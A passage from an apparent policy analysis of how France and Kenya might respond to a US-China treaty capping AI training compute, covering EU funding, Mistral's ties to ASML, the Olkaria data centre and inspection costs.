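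France would also be abandoning a European policy. The EU is planning seven large computing centres, called AI gigafactories, and raising about €30 billion for them. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, puts the investment needed for "tech sovereignty" at €500 billion or more, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. Europe has yet to find most of that money, so a French government might doubt that the plan would succeed. That doubt would make the policy easier to give up, though no minister could voice it in public.

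Money from an AI fund would be trivial beside these sums. France would more plausibly be persuaded by a vote on the ceiling, full access to inspection reports and the right to keep a research team working within the limits. It might get better terms by negotiating jointly with the Netherlands. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in September 2025 and became its largest shareholder. The two governments therefore share an interest in Mistral, and together their countries have a leading AI developer and a machine that the US and China cannot replace.

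France would probably refuse any treaty that the US and China had written without it, even if it agreed with most of the content. Its diplomats have spent the autumn arguing for UN rules and hosting their own meeting. A mild treaty that required testing before release would be much easier for France to accept, since Mistral has already promised in the Paris Call to let independent experts evaluate its models.

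### Kenya

Kenya is used here as an example of poorer countries that use AI but do not build frontier models, although the World Bank classes it as a lower-middle-income country and its technology industry is livelier than those of most of its neighbours. By joining, it would give up almost nothing that it has now. The US and China would still want its signature because of its largest planned project, a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria that Microsoft and G42 announced in May 2024. The centre would start at about 100 megawatts. If an H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is enough power for about 70,000 H100s, which could reach MIRI's ceiling in eight hours. The centre is meant for ordinary cloud computing and may never hold that many AI chips, but a site of that size would need inspectors.

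Kenya is also the country where a modest offer could make the most difference. Reliable internet connections, cheap access to models that work well in Swahili, and training for local engineers would all be useful, and none would bring anyone much closer to building a forbidden model. The two powers would also have to pay for a licensing office and inspections, since Kenya would otherwise spend its own money enforcing a limit it had no plans to exceed. By signing the September declaration, President Ruto joined a request for scientific capacity in every region, so a Kenyan evaluation centre might be welcome too.

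Kenya can now deal with both powers. Huawei built Kenya's national data centre at Konza with Chinese finance, and the Olkaria project was announced while Ruto was on a state visit to Washington. A joint treaty would end Kenya's chance to play one power off against the other, but Kenya would struggle to stay out for long if members restricted sales of the chips in ordinary phones and laptops. It would therefore probably sign, but the risk is that it would do so without much intention of paying for enforcement. The two powers might gain its signature in return for few benefits, but nobody might then check the data centre.
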